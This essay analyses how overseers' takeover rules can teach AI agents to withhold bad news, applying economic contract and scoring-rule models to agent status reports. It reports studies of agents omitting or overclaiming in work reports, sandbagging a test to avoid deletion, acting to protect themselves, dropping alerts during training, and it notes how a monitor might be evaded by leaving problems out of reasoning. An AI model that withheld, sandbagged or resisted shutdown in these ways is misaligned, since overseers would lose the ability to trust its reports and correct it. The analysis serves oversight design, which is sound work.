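# How acting on AI agents' status reports can teach them to withhold information

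## Status reports, interventions and the reasons to stay silent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs or search the web. The people who set the task seldom follow every step, so they rely on the agent's progress reports. They can also stop the agent. These two safeguards can conflict, because an agent that loses its task each time it reports trouble has a reason to report less.

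A coding agent, for example, is moving a company's billing records to a new database. Halfway through, its tests show that the method it chose may lose some old invoices, though the method might still work. The engineer overseeing it has a dozen other agents to look after and follows a simple rule of taking over when an agent mentions serious trouble. The engineer will take the task away if the agent's next progress message describes the failing tests, but will let the agent carry on if the message reads "migration in progress", which is true.

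### What counts as withholding

A status report is an agent's message to its overseer about how far a task has got, what failed and how likely success is. In coding work, it is often most of the information the overseer has. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers hand off a task and come back to a summary, and that other agents resuming the work later rely on the same records.

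An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes the course of the task, such as interrupting it, escalating it to someone else, cancelling it or taking it over. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that a pause button is useless to people who cannot tell what the agent has done. Overseers therefore need information from the agent to intervene, but their interventions may discourage the agent from providing it.

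By reporting "Migration in progress", the agent withholds information, meaning it leaves out something the overseer would want to know but states nothing false. Overclaiming is reporting work or success that the agent's own record contradicts, as it would have done by writing "all tests pass". In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used logs to make this distinction. They gave agents sets of files to review and checked which files each agent had opened. When an agent had skipped some, they recorded an overclaim if it said it had read everything, an omission if it didn't mention the gap, and an admission if it disclosed the gap. This method doesn't require guessing the agent's intent. It also distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or facts about the world rather than the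 agent's record of its own actions.

Honest errors are a separate case. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues describe, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every command began with a comment and the new routine discarded commands that did. Yang and colleagues count the agent's claim as unfaithful, since their category includes claims that the record merely fails to support, but nothing in the episode suggests that the agent had seen the fix fail and kept quiet about it.

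These failures call for different remedies. More testing before the agent reports will reduce honest error, but a gentler takeover rule will not. An audit that compares claims with the log can catch overclaiming. Withholding leaves no false statement to catch, so an auditor has to work out what the report should have contained, and then whether the omission was more than carelessness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SurvAIval*, a set of simulated scenarios in which a human hands an agent a decision about the agent itself. They counted an omission as covert only if what was left out concerned the agent's own removal and the agent had done comparable work properly.

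Agents can withhold good news too. An agent that reports early success may find its session closed or its next target raised. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately failed questions in 24% of episodes when doing well meant that a successor would take over and its weights would be deleted, compared with 5% when its score had no such consequences. AI researchers call this sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases its economic theory of AI agents on the asymmetry behind sandbagging, which is that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. An overseer can ask for proof of a claimed success, but no demonstration can prove that an agent could not have done better. Hidden bad news tends to leave traces, such as a failed test in the log, while hidden good news may leave none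 because the agent never produced the better work. An agent can admit trouble more easily if it loses less in a takeover, but one that hides success needs some assurance about what will happen if it succeeds.

### How an intervention policy reaches the agent

Saying that a takeover goes against an agent's preferences need not imply that the agent feels anything about it. Bergemann and colleagues say an AI system's preferences can be understood either as the rewards that shaped it or as shorthand for behaviour coherent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. Either reading works here, since what matters is how the overseer's rule comes to affect the agent's reports. It can do so through reward during training, through how the agent interprets its situation while it works, or through the developers' choice among versions of the model.

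**Reward during training.** In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring process rates them, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses) makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the training set-up halts any attempt in which the agent reports trouble, and halted attempts earn nothing, the updates will favour attempts without such reports. This happens whether or not the model reasons about the overseer. According to the essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the patterns inside the model that led to the rewarded behaviour gain influence over what it does next. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, defines reward hacking as obtaining reward without doing the intended task, and an agent can do this by staying silent about a failing task.

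Agents can also report less when nobody punishes them for reporting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on a shared reward for results and tested successive versions in staged emergencies. In a scenario where other agents planned a cyberattack, at least one agent alerted the human evaluators in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end, although agents in the last version still considered raising the alarm in 70% of runs. Reporting also fell and stayed low in a scenario about taking control from humans, but in a whistleblowing scenario it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because outside reporting was not rewarded, but they did not isolate the cause.

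**The agent's reading of its situation.** An agent may learn the overseer's rule from its instructions, earlier messages or files it comes across, and write its report accordingly, without any change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues varied what the agent stood to lose. Agents acted to protect themselves and blocked the outcome their principal needed in 24% of episodes when the consequence was permanent deletion, compared with 12% when it was a restricted mode of operation. Their measure covers stalling and refusal as well as silence, so it is evidence about the stakes more than about reporting.

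Beliefs about what earns approval can matter even more. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training, without safety training. They trained copies of it on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Copies taught that it rewards finished tasks broke an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies taught that it rewards honesty. The gap was much smaller in an earlier version of the model (40% against 24%), so training had apparently made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader.

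**Developers' choice among versions.** Companies test several candidate models and release one. Hochberg treats this as selection at a higher level and gives the example of Meta, which privately tried 27 variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. If developers rank candidates by completed tasks, a version that reports trouble freely, and therefore gets stopped more often, will look worse than one that reports less. Good scores can outweigh misgivings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company launched an update of GPT-4o because evaluations and user trials looked favourable, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update within days. The problem with the update was flattery, not withheld information. Selection can also favour openness if developers test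 for withheld information before release and reject the versions that withhold it.

Intervening on a deployed agent doesn't change the model's weights unless the record of the intervention is later used in training. However often an engineer stops an agent, the underlying model stays just as inclined to report trouble, although an agent that keeps notes may read about the earlier stops. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does train on what happens in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turned users' responses into reward and released a new version of its model as often as every five hours. At first it discarded examples that contained an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it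 wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This second habit is almost the reverse of withholding, since interruptions carried no penalty and the model invited more of them than the work required.

OpenAI runs the kind of system that could feed such a loop. Its guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor can stop the conversation when it finds signs that the agent has misread its instructions in a consequential matter, such as transferring sensitive data or making a destructive change. A flag does not prove that the agent did anything wrong. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the action may already be complete, and stopping does not undo it. In *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI tells users to compare the findings with what they had intended; in some cases they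 can then let the agent continue. An agent could not escape this monitor by leaving problems out of its status report, but it might by leaving them out of its reasoning. Hochberg notes that when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag training samples, the company leaves the samples' rewards unchanged because, it says, changing them risks selecting for concealment.

### When honesty pays: a worked example

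We can put numbers on the billing migration example. If left alone, the agent succeeds with probability 0.4, and success is worth 1 to it. A takeover is worth 0.1. If the agent stays silent, the overseer discovers this with probability 0.2, which subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total. Silence is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the agent on average.

If the overseer takes over after a share *q* of reports and otherwise leaves the agent alone, reporting yields an average of 0.1*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 − 0.3*q*. This is at least 0.3, the yield from silence, only while *q* is at most one third. The engineer in the example takes over every time, so silence yields three times as much as a report. Always taking over is also self-defeating, because the engineer then receives no reports to act on. An engineer who takes over after a third of reports hears about every troubled task and steps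 in on a third of them.

Economists call a policy incentive-compatible when reporting honestly is at least as good for the agent as any other report. Bergemann and colleagues also require that the agent do best by following the instruction it then receives, so the policy has to rule out gains from misreporting and then disobeying. Obedience is built into the example, since the agent gives up the task when the overseer steps in.

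In general the highest safe share of takeovers is the expected penalty for silence divided by what the agent loses in a takeover, up to a maximum of one. Here that is 0.1 divided by 0.3. The share rises if takeovers cost the agent less or if silence is easier to discover:

| Change to the example | Silence pays | Reporting pays | Highest share of takeovers at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
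| None | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3*q* | one third |
| Takeover worth 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.2*q* | one half |
| Takeover worth 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1*q* | all |
| Discovery probability 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.3*q* | two thirds |
| Discovery probability 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.3*q* | all |
| No chance of discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3*q* | none |

Whether an agent reports also depends on its own chance of success. With the other numbers unchanged, an agent whose chance has dropped to 0.2 loses nothing by reporting, even if a takeover is certain. An agent with a chance of 0.9 and a small worry will report it only if at most one report in eight leads to a takeover. A strict rule therefore suppresses early, tentative warnings before desperate ones, and early warnings are often more useful.

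All this assumes that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer's rule, or that training has adapted it to both, and that it cares only about average results. It also assumes that a report neither helps nor harms the agent, except that it may lead to a takeover, and that which reports lead to one is random, regardless of their content. Finally, it assumes that the penalty for silence is the same whether or not the task succeeds, and that agents never raise false alarms.

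*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) casts doubt on the last assumption. Its training experiments come close to measuring the threshold. In one set, models had to judge whether a program was correct. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while "buggy" earned its reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. A comparison like the one above predicts that honesty survives when the reward for a proven bug, multiplied by the model's rate of success in proving one, exceeds the reward for the unchecked verdict. Across seven conditions, no run above this predicted threshold ended with honesty collapsed. In six of them, honesty did collapse at some payoffs, though it survived in some runs slightly below the threshold because training made the model better at proving bugs. But when the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times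 that for the unchecked verdict, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. No overseer took over anything in these experiments, but they suggest that payoffs can reward warnings too much as well as too little.

The overseer may not keep to the rule. Once the engineer has read that the migration has a 0.4 chance of success, taking over may look better every time. An agent that expects this faces a *q* of one, whatever the stated policy. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming commitment, meaning that the designer can bind itself in advance to how it will respond. An overseer without that ability has to give the agent another reason to be honest, for instance through contracts that reward the warning itself.

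## Economic models of early warning and cancelled projects

In the billing example, the value of a takeover to the agent was fixed. An overseer who can set that value can also get honest reports by rewarding the agent for warnings. Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out what this costs the overseer in *Is no news bad news?*. They were writing about companies, where the manager of a failing project tends to know about the trouble long before the chief executive does. Their results are theorems about a simple contract, and their evidence is anecdotal because they had no systematic data to test the predictions directly.

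### A project with one warning

In the model, an overseer offers an agent a contract. The agent then puts in high or low effort, which she cannot see, and high effort costs him an extra *k*. Next he privately learns *x*, the project's chance of success. High effort makes a high *x* more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a low *x* may result from low effort or bad luck. He reports a value of *x*, truthfully or not, and she decides whether to cancel. If the project runs to the end, it either succeeds and earns her *G* or fails and costs her *B*, and both see the outcome. A cancelled project earns her nothing and costs her nothing. Finally, she pays him a wage, which may depend on his report, whether she cancelled and how the project turned out.

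The overseer and the agent both care only about averages, and she may not pay him less than a minimum wage *m*. This minimum prevents her from motivating him cheaply with heavy fines for failure, so she has to use bonuses, which a lazy agent sometimes collects by luck.

The contract must both make honest reporting at least as good for the agent as dishonest reporting, whatever *x* turns out to be, and ensure that high effort raises the agent's average wage by at least *k*.

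### Why some warnings are free

When the overseer cannot cancel the project, Levitt and Snyder prove that the cheapest contract ignores the agent's report (their Proposition 1). If wages varied with the report, the agent would report whatever got him the wage package that best suited his *x*. The overseer does better to offer only the package with the widest gap between pay for success and pay for failure, because it gives him the strongest reason to work. He earns *m* if the project fails, and *m* plus a bonus if it succeeds. The bonus equals *k* divided by the amount by which high effort raises the average chance of success (Proposition 2). His report doesn't affect his pay, so he has no reason to lie.

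Suppose *G* and *B* are both 30, the minimum wage is 0 and the cost of effort is 0.5. If the agent is lazy, every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average is one half. If he works hard, the share of projects whose chance falls below *x* is *x*², and the average is two thirds. Effort therefore adds one sixth to the average chance, so the bonus has to be 0.5 divided by one sixth, or 3. The average project returns 10, of which the agent takes 2 in wages and the overseer keeps 8.

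She can use his free report as long as her response still lets her see whether the project succeeds. Levitt and Snyder call such a response noninterventionist. Their example is an investment that pays off only if the project fails, such as a licence for a rival technology. Suppose the licence costs 10 and returns 30 after a failure. A third of projects fail, so she breaks even if she buys it every time. If she buys it only when the agent reports a chance of success below two thirds, she gains almost 3 per project on average, and her wage bill stays at 2. In the billing migration, the engineer could respond this way by keeping a full copy of the old database. The engineer would be safer, and everyone would still find out whether the agent's method worked.

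### What cancelling destroys

The overseer would like to cancel every project with a chance of success below 0.5, because these lose money on average and cancelling them would raise the average return from 10 to 12.5. But if she leaves wages unchanged and pays nothing for cancelled projects, agents will not report bad news. An agent whose project has a 0.2 chance of success, for example, expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from keeping quiet and nothing from speaking up.

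She might instead pay him 1.5 for a cancelled project, which is what a project with a 0.5 chance of success is worth to him. He then reports honestly. But a lazy agent ends up with hopeless projects more often than a diligent one, and he also gets 1.5 for each. Working hard therefore raises the agent's average pay by only 0.25, half of what the effort costs him, so he stops working hard. To restore his motive, she must double both payments, to 6 for a success and 3 for a project cancelled on his warning. Average wages rise to 4.25, and she keeps 8.25, hardly more than if she had never cancelled anything.

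The overseer's only evidence of how hard the worker tried is how the project turns out, and cancelling the project removes that evidence. Levitt and Snyder call a response "interventionist" when it obscures this evidence, and cancelling is the extreme case. Adding people to a project, or even making a well-timed phone call, also obscures it, because the overseer can no longer tell who was responsible for the success.

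Cancelling also makes effort less valuable to the overseer, because hard work on a project she later stops is wasted. When every project runs, high effort adds 10 to the average return; when she stops those below 0.5, it adds 5. Levitt and Snyder conclude that, because effort is worth less and costs more, an overseer who can cancel will never ask for more effort than one who cannot, and will sometimes ask for less (Proposition 4).

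The wages in the example follow a general order (Proposition 5). Success pays best, an admitted failure comes next, and a failure that the agent did not announce pays least. For an overseer who cancels below some cutoff *z*, Proposition 7 gives the exact amounts. Let *H*(*z*) be the average of *x* or *z*, whichever is larger, when the agent works hard, and let *L*(*z*) be the same average when he does not. The cheapest contract that gets both honesty and effort pays:

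- *m* for an unannounced failure
- *m* + *zk* / (*H*(*z*) − *L*(*z*)) for a project cancelled on a warning
- *m* + *k* / (*H*(*z*) − *L*(*z*)) for a success

The larger of *x* and *z* appears because a warning earns the agent as much as a project whose chance is exactly *z*. Below the cutoff his pay does not depend on *x*, so diligence gains him nothing there, and the bonus above the cutoff must be larger to compensate. In the example, *H*(*z*) is 2/3 + *z*³/3 and *L*(*z*) is 1/2 + *z*²/2.

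### How much to cancel

Never cancelling is a mistake (Proposition 3). A project with almost no chance will lose 30 almost for certain, and since it would fail under nearly any agent, stopping it destroys little evidence. Cancelling every losing project is also a mistake, if she wants high effort (Proposition 6). Stopping a project with a chance of 0.49 saves her next to nothing, yet it weakens the agent's motive as much as any other cancellation near the cutoff. The best policy lies between the two:

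| Policy | Share of projects cancelled | Success bonus | Pay for a cancelled project | Average return | Average wages | Overseer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | none | 3 | – | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Cancel below 0.357 | 13% | 4.23 | 1.51 | 12.00 | 2.89 | 9.12 |
| Cancel below 0.5 | 25% | 6 | 3 | 12.5 | 4.25 | 8.25 |

(The figures in the middle row are rounded.) Under the best policy, she knowingly runs the projects with chances between 0.357 and 0.5. Running them lowers her average return by about 0.5 but saves her almost 1.4 in wages.

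This policy requires commitment, but Levitt and Snyder note that the principal can get the same result by leaving the decision to the agent. If the contract pays 1.51 for giving up and 4.23 for success, the agent will give up exactly those projects whose chance of success is below 0.357. Companies can also limit their own interference by moving a team off site with its own budget, or by overloading managers with other work. By this reasoning, being busy may improve the reports that an engineer gets from a dozen AI agents, provided the engineer doesn't respond to every warning that reaches them.

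A footnote in the article describes a policy in which the overseer cancels at random. Suppose she stops 99 of every 100 projects that the agent reports as having a chance below 0.5, lets the hundredth run, and pays 300 for it if it succeeds. An agent with a chance *x* then expects 0.01 × *x* × 300 = 3*x*, the same as if she never cancelled. He has no reason to exaggerate, and hard work pays him as well as before. Average wages return to 2 and the overseer keeps nearly 10.5, more than under any policy in the table. Levitt and Snyder describe the few unpromising projects that she lets run as an audit, and they show that rarer audits with larger prizes come arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome. Theorists of forecasting use random decisions for a similar reason. The policy is difficult in practice, though, because she must promise a bonus ten times what the project could earn her and must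 actually run the hundredth project when it comes up, expecting a loss.

### An overseer who cannot bind herself

When an overseer can neither promise to hold back from cancelling projects nor hand the decision over, the only cancellation policy consistent with honest reports is to cancel every project expected to lose money (Proposition 8). Wages cannot change this, because she must pay the agent the same on average whether the project stops or continues to keep him honest at the cutoff. Her decision therefore depends only on whether she expects the project to make money. In the example, her only option is the last row of the table.

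She may then prefer to hear nothing. At an effort cost of 0.5, warnings are still just worth having, since she keeps 8.25 with them and 8 without. At an effort cost of 0.6, she keeps 7.4 if she pays for honest warnings and 7.6 if she writes a contract under which the agent says nothing informative. She could also accept a lazy agent on a flat wage, which would leave her with 7.5. His warnings would be free because he gains nothing by hiding bad news. At the same effort cost, an overseer who could commit to cancelling only when the chance of success is below roughly 0.335 would keep about 8.55.

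Levitt and Snyder found that letting the two sides renegotiate the contract can have the same effect. They also suggest that the value of early bad news may partly explain why firms so often pay people in ways that depend little on results.

### Reports that arrive over time

In this model the agent reports once. An agent on a long project can also delay reporting, and *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies what keeps him from doing so. The contractor in the paper needs a certain stretch of uninterrupted work to finish. Setbacks occur at random and send him back to the start, and only he sees them. He can keep the running budget for himself instead of working, then cover the lost time by inventing a setback or reporting a real one late.

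The best contract gives the contractor a time budget and a reward that grows with the time he has left when he delivers. If a setback comes when too little time remains to finish, the sponsor cancels or extends the project at random, because he could exploit either response if it were certain. If he knew that a late setback meant cancellation, he would hide it and keep using the budget until time ran out, and if he knew that it meant an extension, he could report setbacks forever. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, reached a similar result for good news. If a funder dismisses everyone who has reported no breakthrough by a fixed date, she will get false reports of breakthroughs. Under their best contract, she puts the agent on probation at that date and may end the project at any moment until he reports progress. He then gets only a short, firm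 deadline to finish, which makes a false claim unattractive.

Commitment also matters in Feng and colleagues' model. Levitt and Snyder's overseer cancels too much when nothing binds her, whereas this model's sponsor would rather extend a project than cancel it after a late setback. Her threat to cancel is therefore hard to believe, so she grants a longer schedule at the outset, even though the project is now worth less to her. She never pays for a warning, because both sides know when a project without setbacks would finish, and a contractor who hides a setback eventually has to explain the delay. An overseer with a good idea of how long a task should take can therefore rely less on paying for bad news.

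*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a case in which the agent writes the reporting rules. A startup must build a prototype and then a product, while an investor funds the work and may stop at any time. The startup wants the funding to continue, and it commits at the start to what it will disclose and when. If the project looks promising, the startup offers only good news. It sets a date for the finished product and says nothing until then, even if it finishes early, because the investor will stop paying once he knows. If the project looks doubtful, that offer won't persuade him to begin, so the startup promises to report completion immediately and to tell him at an interim deadline if it has no prototype. It sets this deadline as late as he will accept. The startup thus promises to report bad news only when the investor would otherwise refuse to start. An overseer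 who assigns every task without conditions gives up the chance to ask for that promise.

An agent can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) models an agent who chooses between searching for proof that a project will work and searching for proof that it won't. The employer sees whatever he finds, so he can't hide it, but he draws a wage for as long as the search lasts, and she can dismiss him at any time. If the reward for bad news is less than the wages he would lose by ending the search, he puts off looking for it until she is close to giving up. He then looks just enough to keep her from doing so, because finding no proof of failure makes her slightly more optimistic.

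The employer's best policy is either to pay nothing for bad news or to pay as much for it as for good news. In some cases she should pay for bad news only when the project looks promising, because she will then rarely have to pay. She can even gain by not watching how the agent divides his time, because he then cannot reassure her with a show of checking. Kuvalekar and Ravi mention that an agent might also fabricate bad news or sabotage the project to earn the reward, but they do not model this.

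Ending a project after bad news need not discourage people from reporting it. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) considers a researcher who must put in effort for each further period of work and who may privately learn that the project is poor. When work on a poor project is wasteful and hearing nothing is a good sign, the funder can end the project after a bad report. The researcher has no wish to hide the news, because the bonus is no longer worth the effort of continuing. Levitt and Snyder's agent, by contrast, has already done his work when he learns his chances, so continuing takes no further effort and might still win him the bonus. How strongly an agent resists a takeover therefore depends on how much effort continuing would take.

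### Good news that brings harder targets

In what economists call the ratchet effect, an overseer learns from an agent's good performance that the agent can do more, and raises the target. An agent who foresees this holds back. Levitt and Snyder compare the overseer in their model, when the overseer cannot make binding commitments, to a regulator facing this problem. Both do worse because they cannot promise not to use what they learn.

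Li's main model shows how the same fear affects reports. A scientist earns a bonus if a drug succeeds, and he may privately find strong evidence that it will. If the funder learns this, she can keep him working for a smaller bonus, because success has become more likely. He therefore has a reason to hide the finding and keep working for the larger one. Li proves that the funder can do no better than to set all the bonuses in advance, regardless of what the scientist reports. The bonuses rise while she wants him to keep looking for evidence, then drop to a level at which only someone who has found it will continue. The US National Institutes of Health do something similar. They generally set a grant's yearly amounts at the start, though they use annual progress reports to decide whether it continues. The funder would do no better if the scientist could prove his finding, because he could still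 hide it, as a sandbagging agent does.

A fixed schedule does not help when the agent dislikes what the overseer does with the news. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Screening for breakthroughs*, give the example of a manager who hides how skilled a subordinate has become for fear that headquarters will move the person elsewhere. They propose a deadline. An agent that has disclosed nothing gets generous terms before the deadline and poor terms after it, much as unemployment benefit in Germany and France drops after a set period. The terms are set so that, at every moment, the agent does at least as well by disclosing at once as by waiting.

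### Authority and lighter penalties

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever knows enough to make the decision in practice. In its model, which gives wages no role, a boss and a subordinate each investigate possible projects. If the boss learns which one suits her best, she picks it; if she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The more likely she is to overrule him, the less he gains from investigating, so he investigates less. An overloaded boss overrules less often, so she has less control but her subordinates show more initiative.

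Aghion and Tirole then let the subordinate decide whether to share something that would make the boss's own investigation easier. If she becomes informed, he gets her favourite project, which is worth a fraction β of his own favourite to him. If she doesn't, he gets his favourite with probability *e*, the chance that his own investigation succeeds. He shares only if β is greater than *e*, so a capable subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's will keep quiet. If β is 0.5 and *e* is 0.7, for example, helping her lowers his expected benefit. He stays silent to avoid being overruled, not to avoid a penalty, and if he held the authority he would lose nothing by sharing. When their interests are close, however, being subordinate may encourage him to share. For AI agents, the result would mean that withholding becomes more attractive as an agent gets better at a task, unless its aims also move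 closer to the overseer's.

The arithmetic is simpler when the report concerns something the agent has already done. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked how lightly the law should treat people who report their own offences. If inspectors catch an offender with probability 0.1 and the fine is 100, an offender who stays silent expects to pay 10, so he will confess if the fine for confessing is no more than 10. Setting that fine at 10 deters the offence as much as before, and the authority no longer has to inspect those who confess. The same rule applied in the billing example.

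Confession is easy to obtain here partly because it destroys no evidence. The offence is over, and the authority learns everything it wanted to know. That fits an agent admitting that it has already deleted the wrong file, but it fits less well when an agent thinks its current method may fail, because the overseer's response then determines whether anyone ever finds out if the method would have failed.

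### What carries over to AI agents

The agents in these models are people or firms that want money, and most of them dislike work. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on AI shopping assistants that recommend more expensive goods to users they take to be rich, asks whether the theory applies to an agent with learned preferences and no intentions. The paper assumes neither intentions nor a utility function and measures how the agent's output changes with its input. One could study status reports the same way, by keeping the task fixed, changing how the overseer responds to bad news, and checking whether the reports change.

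*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that scheming, which it defines to include deliberate withholding, is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an AI agent has private information, is aware of being overseen, and has a goal that conflicts with its principal's. The argument depends on that conflict. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the conflict comes from the cost of effort. For AI agents, *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) attributes it to people's difficulty in conveying what they want and to contradictory goals that the agent has picked up from different sources. An agent with such goals might hide problems even under a contract that would get honest reports from a worker who only wanted to avoid effort.

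The closest thing to a wage is reward during training, but the overseer doesn't have to pay for it. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the only reason to let losing projects run is to reduce the wage bill. A trainer can offer 6 for success and 3 for an admitted failure as easily as 3 and 1.5. There is also no minimum wage, since a trainer can make the penalty for an unannounced failure as large as she likes, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how attempts rank. Li notes that in his model, too, the funder could get the ideal outcome and keep all the gains if she could impose negative payments.

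The proportions between the rewards do apply to AI agents. If success earns 1 and an unannounced failure earns 0, the reward for admitting trouble should equal the probability of success below which the overseer wants to step in. A reward of 0.7 would teach the agent to hand back tasks it had a two-in-three chance of completing. The loss of evidence from stopping tasks early also applies. With the example's probabilities, diligent work raises the average reward by one sixth if every task runs to the end, but by only one twelfth if the overseer stops every task whose chance of success is below 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.5 for each. Training would then provide a weaker signal for diligence, and the agent would probably need more attempts to learn it.

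Effort is harder to translate to AI agents. An agent can reason for longer, run more tests or read more files, but training may penalise it for long attempts. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds the choice of which model to use for a task as another hidden action, and warns that paying agents by the amount of computation distorts their incentives. The money presumably goes to whoever operates the agent, so this problem concerns firms at least as much as models. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the experimenters varied each model's share of a team's return to see whether effort changed where the classical theory of teamwork predicts. They did not test whether models report trouble.

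Much of an AI agent's effort is also visible in its logs, whereas Levitt and Snyder's overseer sees only the outcome. They expected firms to monitor people directly where this is cheap, as with bank tellers, and to pay for warnings where it isn't, as in research. Unlike the overseer of a human project, someone who takes over a coding task from an AI agent can let a copy of the agent finish it in an isolated environment and see how it would have turned out. Cancelling would then destroy little evidence, and the overseer could audit a few abandoned tasks without bearing the losses of a real failure. This is much harder for tasks that involve other people or change things outside the computer.

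An overseer may also find it easier to commit to a rule for stepping in, because she can write it into the program that runs the agent, though she can also rewrite it. In the models of Senkov and of Kuvalekar and Ravi, agents have a motive to prolong a project because their income lasts as long as it does. AI agents have no obvious counterpart to this motive unless training happened to favour long attempts. Once training is over, the overseer can no longer use rewards to encourage early warnings. She has to choose an agent that learned under suitable rewards, and she has reason to keep her responses close to the ones it met in training.

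## Scoring models in which a report also decides the outcome

The contracts in the previous section reward an agent for how a project ends. An overseer can also reward the report itself, by asking the agent for its probability of success and scoring that number for accuracy once the outcome is known. This works for a forecaster who cares only about the reward, but less well for an agent whose forecast decides whether it keeps the task.

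### Paying for accuracy

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that reports 0.4 loses 0.36 if it succeeds and 0.16 if it fails. If its true chance is *p* and it reports *r*, its average penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

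The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the agent reports its true chance. A rule for scoring forecasts is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best score on average, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but its penalty for small lies is light. Exaggerating by 0.2 worsens the average score by 0.04, and exaggerating by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01.

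*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that there are many other such rules, roughly one for every strictly convex function (a curve that bends upwards everywhere). They all reward honesty, but some give a forecaster more reason to gather evidence first. For example, if an expert can flip a coin several times before forecasting how it will land, and each flip takes effort, the number of flips worth making depends on the rule. An AI agent faces a similar choice when it decides how many tests to run before it reports.

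### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about the weekend. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely, or in a rented banquet hall if it is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose she rents the hall if he reports a chance of rain of 0.5 or more, and the booking is worth 0.04 to him in units of his Brier score. If he believes the chance is 0.35, reporting 0.5 worsens his expected score by 0.0225 but gets him the booking. He will exaggerate whenever his belief lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Outside that range he tells the truth, because he either gets the booking anyway or would have to exaggerate so much that his score would suffer by more than the booking is worth.

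Boutilier's forecaster receives two payoffs for one report, the score and the benefit of whatever decision the report triggers. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which sets the score so that the two payoffs together behave like a proper score. He proves that a compensation rule works if and only if it equals some proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. Here the mayor deducts 0.04 from the score whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering her decision.

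The decision maker needs to know only roughly how large the forecaster's stake is. With the Brier score, if her estimate is wrong by 0.01, he will shift his report by at most 0.1, and only to move it across the threshold. Near the threshold, the venues are almost equally good for her, so the mistake does her little harm. Boutilier derives similar bounds for other scores and also considers hiding the decision rule from the forecaster, which weakens the motive to lie but doesn't remove it.

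A forecaster might also say nothing if he expects to like what the mayor does without his advice. To prevent this whatever he expects, Boutilier requires that an honest report leave him at least as well off as his favourite decision would. The billing agent from the first section expects 0.4 if the engineer leaves it alone and 0.1 if she takes over. If she would leave it alone when it said nothing, and nobody would ever discover the omission, she has to add an average of 0.3 to what the agent gets from each takeover that follows an honest report. She doesn't need to add anything if the agent already prefers the same decision she does, so Boutilier recommends asking experts whose interests in the decision are small or close to one's own.

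### When the decision hides the evidence

An engineer who abandons a method because of an agent's report never learns whether the method would have worked, so she can't score the report. By contrast, a mayor can always score a rain forecast, because where she holds her ceremony doesn't affect the weather. When a decision can prevent a report from being scored, even an agent with no stake in that decision has a reason to lie.

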